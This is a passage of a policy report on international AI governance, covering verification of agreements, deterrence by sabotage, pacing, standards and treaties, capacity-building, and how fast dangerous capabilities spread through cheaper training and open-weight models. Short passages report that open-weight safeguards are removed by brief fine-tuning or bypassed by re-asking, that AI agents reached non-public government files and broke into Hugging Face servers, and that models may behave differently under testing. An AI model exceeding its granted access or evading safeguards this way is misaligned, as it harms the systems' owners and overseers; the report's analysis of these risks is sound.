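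Even a project that included both the United States and China would still need verification. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, since members of a shared institution can see how it uses them. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with resources important to its members' security and prosperity. But each member would also want to know that the others weren't secretly running a better project, which would again mean searching for hidden data centres, with the same difficulties. A joint project would also concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation.

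A national AI project could prepare for cooperation with rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised American effort pay for research on verification, including through a defence contract with Nvidia. The project could then switch from building AI as fast as possible to an international agreement on delay. Rivals would have reason to distrust a country that prepared for arms control while racing ahead, but if the country waited to start the research until it wanted an agreement, the verification methods might not be ready in time.

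### Altman's three paths

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three ways the race might end. The Information reported his remarks to staff on 19 October, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. He appeared to favour an international body modelled on the IAEA. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), it would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of computing power worldwide.

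Altman called the second path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested a CERN for AI. The leading laboratories would merge, or channel their work through one consortium that supplied models to participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. On the third path, one developer would build a self-improving AI system and become rich and powerful enough to cut its rivals off from chips. He named this path after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, but said he thought the path was terrible.

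Each path would remove the motive to race in a different way. With an inspectorate, a company or state could slow down without fearing that its rivals were secretly carrying on. After a merger, the merged laboratories would no longer compete with each other, though a merger of Western companies would leave Chinese ones outside. On the third path, the race would intensify until somebody won it. A developer who expects that outcome has a strong reason to cut back on safety now, since coming second could mean losing all access to chips.

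Altman seems to feel this pressure himself. The News International reports that he told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, even as he described ways to end the competition. Infobae reports that the company plans to decide within a year which approach to support. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. The three would still compete with each other under common standards, which would reduce the motive to cut safety only if each member expected the others to obey them.

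### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that trust will lead rival states to give up the race. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are vulnerable and no great power would let another gain permanent superiority.

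In the game, sabotage serves as both monitoring and punishment. If it left a state that raced alone with a payoff of 1, restraint would still require a one-in-three chance of being caught, but if it left the state with 0, a one-in-four chance would be enough. Sabotage doesn't require a treaty, which is an advantage while governments are reluctant to sign one.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or credible enough. Nuclear deterrence concerns an unmistakable act, the launch of a weapon. AI progress is gradual, so a government would have to decide which training run was dangerous, perhaps from incomplete intelligence. It might start a war over an ordinary commercial project, or wait until a dangerous one had already succeeded. Sabotage also requires knowing where the chips are, and states that expected attacks would have reason to hide or bury their data centres, or spread training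 across many sites. This would also make ordinary verification harder.

An attack might not achieve much either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A cyberattack on a training run might delay the developer by only a few weeks, since the developer would still have its staff and most of its knowledge. Bombing would do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is believable only if the attacker is prepared for retaliation.

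Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want states to say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough transparency for rivals to tell a threatening project from a harmless one. That transparency would need much of the same verification as a treaty. Deterrence might get two hostile states to accept inspections that neither would accept as a favour, but it doesn't remove the need for them. It may also do little about misalignment, because both states could carelessly build systems that fell just short of what would provoke an attack.

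### Pacing, and talks between the United States and China

In summer 2026, people inside the AI industry began to call for "pacing", or deliberately controlling the speed of development. Staff at AI companies titled their July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The term doesn't commit anyone to a halt, which may be part of its appeal, since a company can support a slower pace without saying how slow it should be or who should decide.

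Some supporters connect pacing to verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for government support for tools that would help people control the pace of automated AI development. It argues that with these tools, both countries could slow down without naively trusting each other. Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. ThePrint quotes them as saying the body should help coordinate "leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk".

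Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* reproduces a 22 October post by The Information about an OpenAI effort, which staff call "pacing 2.0", to set limits on AI systems that can keep improving themselves. A company that adopts such limits alone is in the same position as a state that restrains itself while others race. It may keep to them for a while if it has a comfortable lead or fears its own systems enough, but how long they last will depend partly on what its rivals do.

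At the United Nations in September, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Aguirre welcomes the calls for pacing but wants individual countries to act at once by licensing AI companies, forbidding work on systems that improve themselves, and excluding companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. Countries could do this without waiting for a treaty, but it would not reassure the American government about Chinese developers or the Chinese government about American ones.

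The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same month. Talks don't give either side a way to detect cheating, so in the first game they would change nothing. In the second, where both governments fear losing control, talks could help each side believe that the other shares its fear and would match its restraint. The two governments have reached a similar understanding before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They didn't provide a way to check this, but neither country has much to gain by handing that decision to a machine.

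States would be more tempted to break a limit on training, so verifying it would take better evidence. The dialogue could start with the technical work on which rivals can most safely cooperate, such as designing a network tap together and testing whether either side's engineers can fool it. If Harack and colleagues are right about the five years, governments that want to verify a limit in the early 2030s need to begin that work now.

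## Present harms and unequal access: standards and capacity-building

People who put present harms first want common standards for how companies and governments use AI. They also want capacity-building, so that more states can enforce those standards and share in the technology's benefits. Talks between the United States and China leave out most countries, and a limit on future training runs would do little for people already harmed by existing systems.

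### Harms that already have victims

Over several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It relied partly on software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and many families had to repay sums they couldn't afford. In 2024 fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering company Arup after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of colleagues. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, spoke about deepfakes at a UN meeting in July 2026. She cited reports that 99 per cent of deepfake content is sexual and 96 per cent targets women and girls. These percentages are uncertain because nobody has a complete count of deepfakes.

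AI's part in a particular job loss is harder to establish, but the job losses people fear could also affect public finances across borders. If a European bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI service from California, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the profits arise abroad, where it can't tax them. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. Governments whose workers lose their jobs may therefore have less money to help them.

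Many countries also depend on a few foreign firms. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. A hospital that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it because of a dispute that does not involve the hospital's own government. When the American order in June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, users everywhere lost access to them for 18 days (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

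These harms often fall on people with little power to object. The Dutch parents at least had courts, journalists and a parliament, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In a country without a working regulator, a parent in the same position might never learn that software was involved. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that are outside existing international initiatives on AI governance.

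Lack of access to AI is a harm too. Software can help find tuberculosis in chest X-rays, which matters most where there are few radiologists. If a clinic can't afford the software or the electricity to run it, some patients who would have recovered elsewhere will go untreated.

Someone who holds this view can accept that a future system might do far more damage. But the harms to the Dutch parents have already happened, and governments that neglect such harms give people little reason to trust them with larger powers later.

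### Who writes standards

ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Experts from the member countries, many of them company employees, write the drafts. A standard passes the final vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

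The committee's best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct problems, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. A company with a process for dealing with bias can be certified even if its hiring software treats women unfairly.

States have a more direct role at ITU, whose Study Group 17 writes security standards. The group's work items on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. At its June 2026 meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries eligible for World Bank help, including 17 from sub-Saharan Africa. Poorer countries are much better represented there than in most discussions of advanced AI, though a delegation of one or two officials can't follow 25 technical drafts as closely as a large company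 can.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO and ITU standards are voluntary by default. A parliament can make a standard compulsory, or presume that companies following it comply with the law, as the European Union's AI Act does for standards the EU has approved. A government can also require the standard in its contracts. If a health ministry buys diagnostic software only from companies certified to the standard, foreign companies will seek certification even if their own countries have no AI law.

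Trade rules add some pressure to adopt international standards, because members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on them where they are relevant and suitable. A country that copies an ISO standard is therefore fairly safe from accusations of protecting its own industry, while one that demands more may have to justify the extra requirements. This helps a small regulator that adopts a good standard, but it can discourage a country from improving on a weak one.

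*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) explains why standards are often weak. ISO, IEC, ITU and the engineers' association IEEE all write standards for AI, so companies can choose whichever standard suits them. Companies also supply much of the expertise and have the least to gain from strict protections. Civil society groups could balance the companies' influence, but most lack the money and technical staff to take part, and Roberts and colleagues doubt that offering them more seats would be enough.

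Some questions are also unsuitable for a technical committee. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants from one group would repay, but only 500 of 1,000 from another, whose members earn less because employers have discriminated against them. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. To approve 65 per cent of each, it would have to refuse 150 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 150 in the second who would not. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness, but choosing between them is a political decision.

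States may also mean very different things by "fairness". All G20 members support it as a principle, but Roberts and colleagues contrast the EU's move to ban facial recognition with China's acceptance of systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

### One treaty duty, step by step

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the treaty's contents and the negotiations. Under the treaty, people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about the system and challenge its decisions before a competent authority.

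Suppose that software leads a welfare office to stop a woman's housing benefit. The treaty would help her as follows:

1. Her state ratifies the treaty. Signing it is not enough.
2. The state writes the duty into its own law, including what records the office must keep and who hears complaints.
3. The office gives her enough information about the software to contest the decision.
4. She complains to the authority, which has whatever powers national law gives it to correct the mistake.
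5. The state reports to the other parties on how it is carrying out the treaty.

Most of this happens inside one country. The treaty obliges the state to provide a way to complain, but no international inspector looks at the woman's file. Its help also depends on who made the decision:

| Who uses the software | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| A welfare office | Yes |
| A company acting for the welfare office | Yes |
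| A bank deciding on its own loans | Only if the state chooses to apply the treaty's duties to private companies |
| An intelligence agency protecting national security | No |

For private companies, a state can instead take "other appropriate measures", but it must declare which approach it has chosen. Hoxtell explains that the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, would not accept binding rules for the private sector, while EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state exempted them. The United States also wanted broader coverage of national security than the EU did. Civil society groups objected to the gaps in both areas. Companies were less concerned, and their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

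The treaty therefore does more about discrimination by governments than by banks and employers. It offers nothing to a worker whose employer lawfully replaces her with AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the organization's Parliamentary Assembly said in October 2026 that the transition to AI must protect workers. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, however.

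By September 2025, 16 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Hoxtell's timeline. Armenia signed in January 2026 (Report, *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention*, 2026). The European Parliament has since backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, leaving the final decision to EU governments, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. Any state can apply to join, but none of these signatories is African. Roberts and colleagues point out that states have refused to join earlier Council of Europe treaties because they had no part in writing them.

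### What capacity-building transfers, and who pays

A right to complain is worth little if the authority that hears complaints can't understand the software. Capacity-building programmes try to supply what is missing, with different risks for each kind of help:

| What a country receives | What it can then do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Write rules, question suppliers and adapt models | Trained people leave for better-paid jobs |
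| Computing power | Run models for local universities, firms and hospitals | Machines break down, or a foreign provider withdraws access |
| Data | Make systems that work in local languages and conditions | Foreign companies take the data and sell back the product |
| Regulators | Investigate complaints and test systems | The government ignores them or uses them against its critics |

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had proposed, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. It encourages states and international organisations to give developing countries help when they ask for it, but is not binding and provides no money. The Secretary-General later sent the Assembly a report on voluntary ways to pay for this work, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij were still proposing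 a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme, as part of a wider framework for shared computing, training centres and data in many languages. A voluntary fund would depend on rich states and companies, which could stop paying if their priorities changed.

Meanwhile, China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to Arab48. States usually have to ratify such an agreement before it binds them, so the signatures are only a first step towards a working organisation.

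President Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). Split evenly among roughly 130 developing countries, that is fewer than 40 places each, which could make a real difference to a small ministry but would not be enough to staff a national industry.

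China has its own reasons to help. Officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them, and members may support Chinese positions on standards or American chip controls. Aid from American companies brings similar dependence. A country can reduce this dependence by accepting help from both sides, or by running open-weight models itself. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, recommends open models to the Global South because countries can adapt them to local needs, according to Xinhua. But people who fear misuse worry about the publication of these models.

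### What is known of results

Very little evidence shows whether capacity-building reduces harm. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has offered to help countries carry out the recommendation on AI ethics that its members adopted in 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023, fewer than a quarter of members had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools. That figure measures participation, not how many wrongful decisions were prevented or corrected.

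The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews public information about 24 countries up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing systems, checking compliance and holding anyone accountable. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The review can't show whether an agency with good documents does good work, but its findings suggest that training staff to test systems is more urgent than founding another office.

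Earlier efforts to expand internet access give some reason for caution. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ITU and UNESCO set up a Broadband Commission in 2010 and that 2.2 billion people are still offline. Many others got online in that time, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the commission. An AI programme could avoid this uncertainty by recording how many complaints a regulator resolves and how often it finds a faulty system, both before the programme starts and a few years later, and comparing the results with those of similar countries that had not yet received help.

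### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in 2025 to give every state a place in the discussion. The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The next is in New York in May 2027. Biometric Update reports that the Assembly also planned an informal session for 15 December 2026 to build political support.

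The Dialogue can't adopt a treaty, because its mandate excludes negotiation. Camelli and de Mooij add that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. They want its meetings to lead to a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate, including common rules for how public agencies buy and supervise AI. Baerbock admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker.

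In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). States also disagreed about rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to ground AI governance in international human rights law, but the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

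An agreement on access would address one part of the concern about present harms but could neglect another. A government may want chips and training to improve its hospitals, to watch its opponents, or both. Its citizens might get better medical care but still have no way to challenge a wrongful accusation.

Critics made a similar complaint about a commission that the UN launched in Geneva the same week to widen access to AI. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no civil society groups or academics. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed an open letter about their absence, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people hear soonest from the people AI affects.

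### The dispute over the Security Council

In September 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss existential risks from AI. A critic in IPS Journal objects that the briefing left out social, economic and labour effects, which she says already harm people and can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. She also objects that, apart from the Council's members, the speakers were heads of technology companies and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, with no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South.

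The Council's defenders reasonably answer the first complaint by saying that its job is international peace and security, and many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. A biased hiring system is a serious injustice, but the body that authorises sanctions and military force is poorly suited to deal with it. Critics reply that splitting responsibility among all the agencies leaves nobody in charge.

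However, the mandate doesn't explain the choice of speakers. A discussion of war or loss of control could have included an expert from Nairobi or Dhaka, because people there would live with the consequences too. The critic notes that the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-leads the UN's scientific panel with Bengio. According to Biometric Update, Sam Altman himself told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

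The critic supports the Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution to oversee frontier AI, but wants its evaluations to cover effects on people as well as dangerous capabilities. She cites the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that governments can create a body quickly once they agree on its job, though they have not yet agreed on the job of a frontier AI institution.

### Can national law handle these harms?

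A Kenyan court is better placed than a committee in Geneva to decide whether a Kenyan employer treated an applicant unfairly. Dennis and colleagues left bias mitigation largely to national governments for similar reasons. A state that already has good laws and regulators may need little help.

But many states lack those regulators, and even good laws are hard to enforce against a company abroad. If one small country demands to inspect a hiring system, the developer can stop selling there and lose little revenue. The same demand from fifty countries would be harder to refuse. Those countries could also share the cost of audits. If a thorough audit cost $200,000, a joint one would cost each of them $4,000. Each country would still have to check how the system handled its own languages and laws.

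More capacity won't help if a government does not want to protect people. The Netherlands is a rich democracy with plenty of lawyers and engineers, and its tax authority still harmed thousands of families. Training and computing power could also make an abusive government more effective. Donors can require independent regulators and a right of appeal, but a government that dislikes these conditions may turn to a donor that sets none. International help works best where somebody inside the country, such as a court or a determined regulator, is ready to use it.

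### Are standards too slow?

The Council of Europe made AI a priority in July 2019 and opened its treaty for signature in September 2024, and ChatGPT appeared in between. If an ISO standard takes three years and developers replace their best models every six months, six generations of models will appear before it is finished. Hoxtell describes the underlying difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and later its use is too established to change easily.

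This is a serious objection to detailed tests, because a standard that lists the tasks an AI agent must pass could be out of date before it is published. It is a weaker objection to duties about how organisations treat people. A person accused of fraud needs an explanation and a way to appeal, whether the accusation was based on a simple scoring program in 2015 or a language model in 2026. The negotiators of the European treaty deliberately avoided tying its duties to particular technologies.

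Governments can also act before the standards are ready, and Biometric Update reports that the World Bank has advised them to do so. For example, a ministry can refuse to buy a system that keeps no records, then adopt a common record format later. But when governments act early, companies face different rules in different countries, which is hardest on small developers.

### Why some want the same regulators for present and future harms

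People who worry about discrimination and people who worry about loss of control often compete for attention. Roberts and colleagues found the same split among governments, with Britain putting more weight on long-term safety and the EU on existing harms. They also warn that large AI companies could gain influence over a powerful new agency. They say these companies have been moving the discussion away from the harms their products already cause.

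Others want shared institutions, because much of the work is the same. A regulator needs the power to demand documents, staff who can test a system, a way to receive incident reports, and authority to stop a system that is causing harm. It needs these whether welfare software is rejecting the wrong people or an AI agent is breaking into a server. The World Internet Conference proposes common arrangements for evaluation, verification, incident reporting and capacity-building that would cover fraud and false information as well as catastrophic risks.

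An incident in Australia shows how the two concerns can overlap. In September 2026 the prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A later government review found no access to sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. A privacy regulator investigating whose records were at risk would start with the same logs as a safety researcher investigating why the agent reached the files, and both would need OpenAI to provide them.

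A regulator that handles ordinary complaints would also get regular practice. An agency that existed only to prevent a catastrophe might go years without a real case, so its staff might not know whom to call in an emergency.

Using one agency for both present harms and unlikely disasters has limits, though. An expert in discrimination law can't necessarily tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and an agency with thousands of complaints about refused loans may keep postponing work on unlikely disasters. The agency could have separate specialist teams that share its legal powers and incident reports but have their own protected budgets. For a country that can barely afford one regulator, this would be much cheaper than building two.

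## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

A country building its first AI regulator has more time if dangerous capabilities stay with a few companies for years than if they reach everyone within months. People who fear misuse also favour different policies depending on how fast they expect these capabilities to spread. Controls on suppliers and checks on how chips are used can give governments years to prepare if the spread is slow. If it is fast, governments would do better to spend the money on defences and on helping states that lack the experts to defend themselves.

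People outside the leading companies can get a capability by training an equally good model or by obtaining a copy of an existing one. Training gets cheaper every year, but obtaining a copy is much faster.

### The falling cost of training

Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability, comes from better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used less than a sixth as much to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released 21 months later and scores higher on Epoch's index of general ability (133 against 126). At that rate, the computing power needed falls by nearly two thirds each year.

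One pair of models is weak evidence, but the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is also about threefold a year. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out later training, which has contributed a lot to recent progress.

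*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. The paper places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. It assumes that a model's ability is *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing power used in training and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. As *b* rises, a developer can reach the same ability with a smaller *F*. The weak point is *k*, which the paper estimates from 12 of Meta's Llama models. If the true *k* were a fifth lower, the yearly factor would be more than nine.

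The MIRI analysis estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 at the median across levels, or about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. For each level, the author drew a line through successive models that had reached it with less computing power than any before. Each line includes only a few models, so one unusual model can change the result enormously. According to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter, this method has produced figures as high as 30,000-fold a year. The reviewer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

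Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches $1 million after ln 100 / ln *r* years:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | $6 million | 1.7 years |
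| 60 times | $1.7 million | 1.1 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, which would cut the 4.2 years to 3.4.

The higher rates would make a halt much harder to maintain. MIRI's draft treaty exempts sixteen chips from monitoring. If those chips needed five years to match a given model when the treaty began, then at 16 times a year they would need less than four months a year later, unless the treaty's limits on research had slowed progress.

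Part of the disagreement is over whether to count distillation, in which developers who are catching up train a model on the answers of a better one. The Epoch review mentions an early case in which the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing power. For someone worried about proliferation, the estimate should include such shortcuts, which is a reason to take the higher figures seriously. But distillation requires access to the better model, so a company may slow its followers by spotting and blocking customers who copy its model's answers.

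Small groups may also benefit less than these averages suggest. In experiments described in the review, the transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold in very small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If other improvements follow this pattern, they help someone with a small budget less than they help a large company.

### What publication changes

All the times in the table assume that somebody has to train an equally capable model. If a developer publishes the weights of one, a group with no training budget can have the capability as soon as it downloads them.

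Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading model in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favours open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of repeated estimates. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

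Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scores 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The three scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch also thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and companies sometimes don't release their best models.

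In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

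Other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag at six to seven months, using a newer model, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). These figures don't show whether the lag will stay the same. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, it was still significantly behind the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

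A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a leading model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace continued, a lag of four to seven months would mean that closed models could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open ones could.

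Once a model is public, its safeguards offer little protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. These models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

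### Smuggled chips

Chip controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only if they keep the chips from getting through. Gomes describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, but one of 10²⁶ would take 19 months.

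The case proves that smuggling happens on a scale large enough to train a useful model, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there is, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smugglers, foreign cloud companies and larger numbers of weaker chips, so regulators see less of what they do. That is plausible, but a government could accept some evasion if the controls still made large projects slower and more expensive.

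The Justice Department's case is better evidence about a race between states or a halt than about terrorism, because a small group with a published model can usually get the few chips it needs without breaking the law.

### Having a model and doing harm with it

Someone who has downloaded a capable model may still be unable to hurt anyone with it. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as good advice.

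The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The novices were split into two groups of about equal size, one with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. The main measure was completing the core series of tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) managed to do.

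This is only partly reassuring about those models. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who might need help with different steps.

The trial also can't show what novices could do with current models. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, scores 147, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. The index doesn't measure how much a model helps with laboratory work, so the difference might matter a great deal or hardly at all. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

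Cyberattacks don't have the same practical barrier as laboratory work, because a model can carry out many of the steps itself. One of AISI's simulated attacks takes 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Without human guidance, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026, up to step 11, then stalled.

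These simulations are often easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A bank with a good security team would be a harder target, though a small hospital with nobody watching its network might not be. There is also evidence from real software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

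Defenders can download the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

### What each reading of the evidence favours

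People who expect biology to remain hard for novices have good reason to favour screening DNA orders. Screening still works after a model is public, because nobody can download a virus sample. Limiting access to the best models may also be worth the drawbacks in this case, even if it only briefly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The evidence on cyberattacks favours defences and capacity-building. Suppose defenders learn of a new method of attack when a closed model first uses it, and open models can use it six months later. A hospital that needs a year to update its systems would then be exposed for six months. Giving defenders earlier access would help only if they could act on it, so poorer states would need engineers and money as well as warnings.

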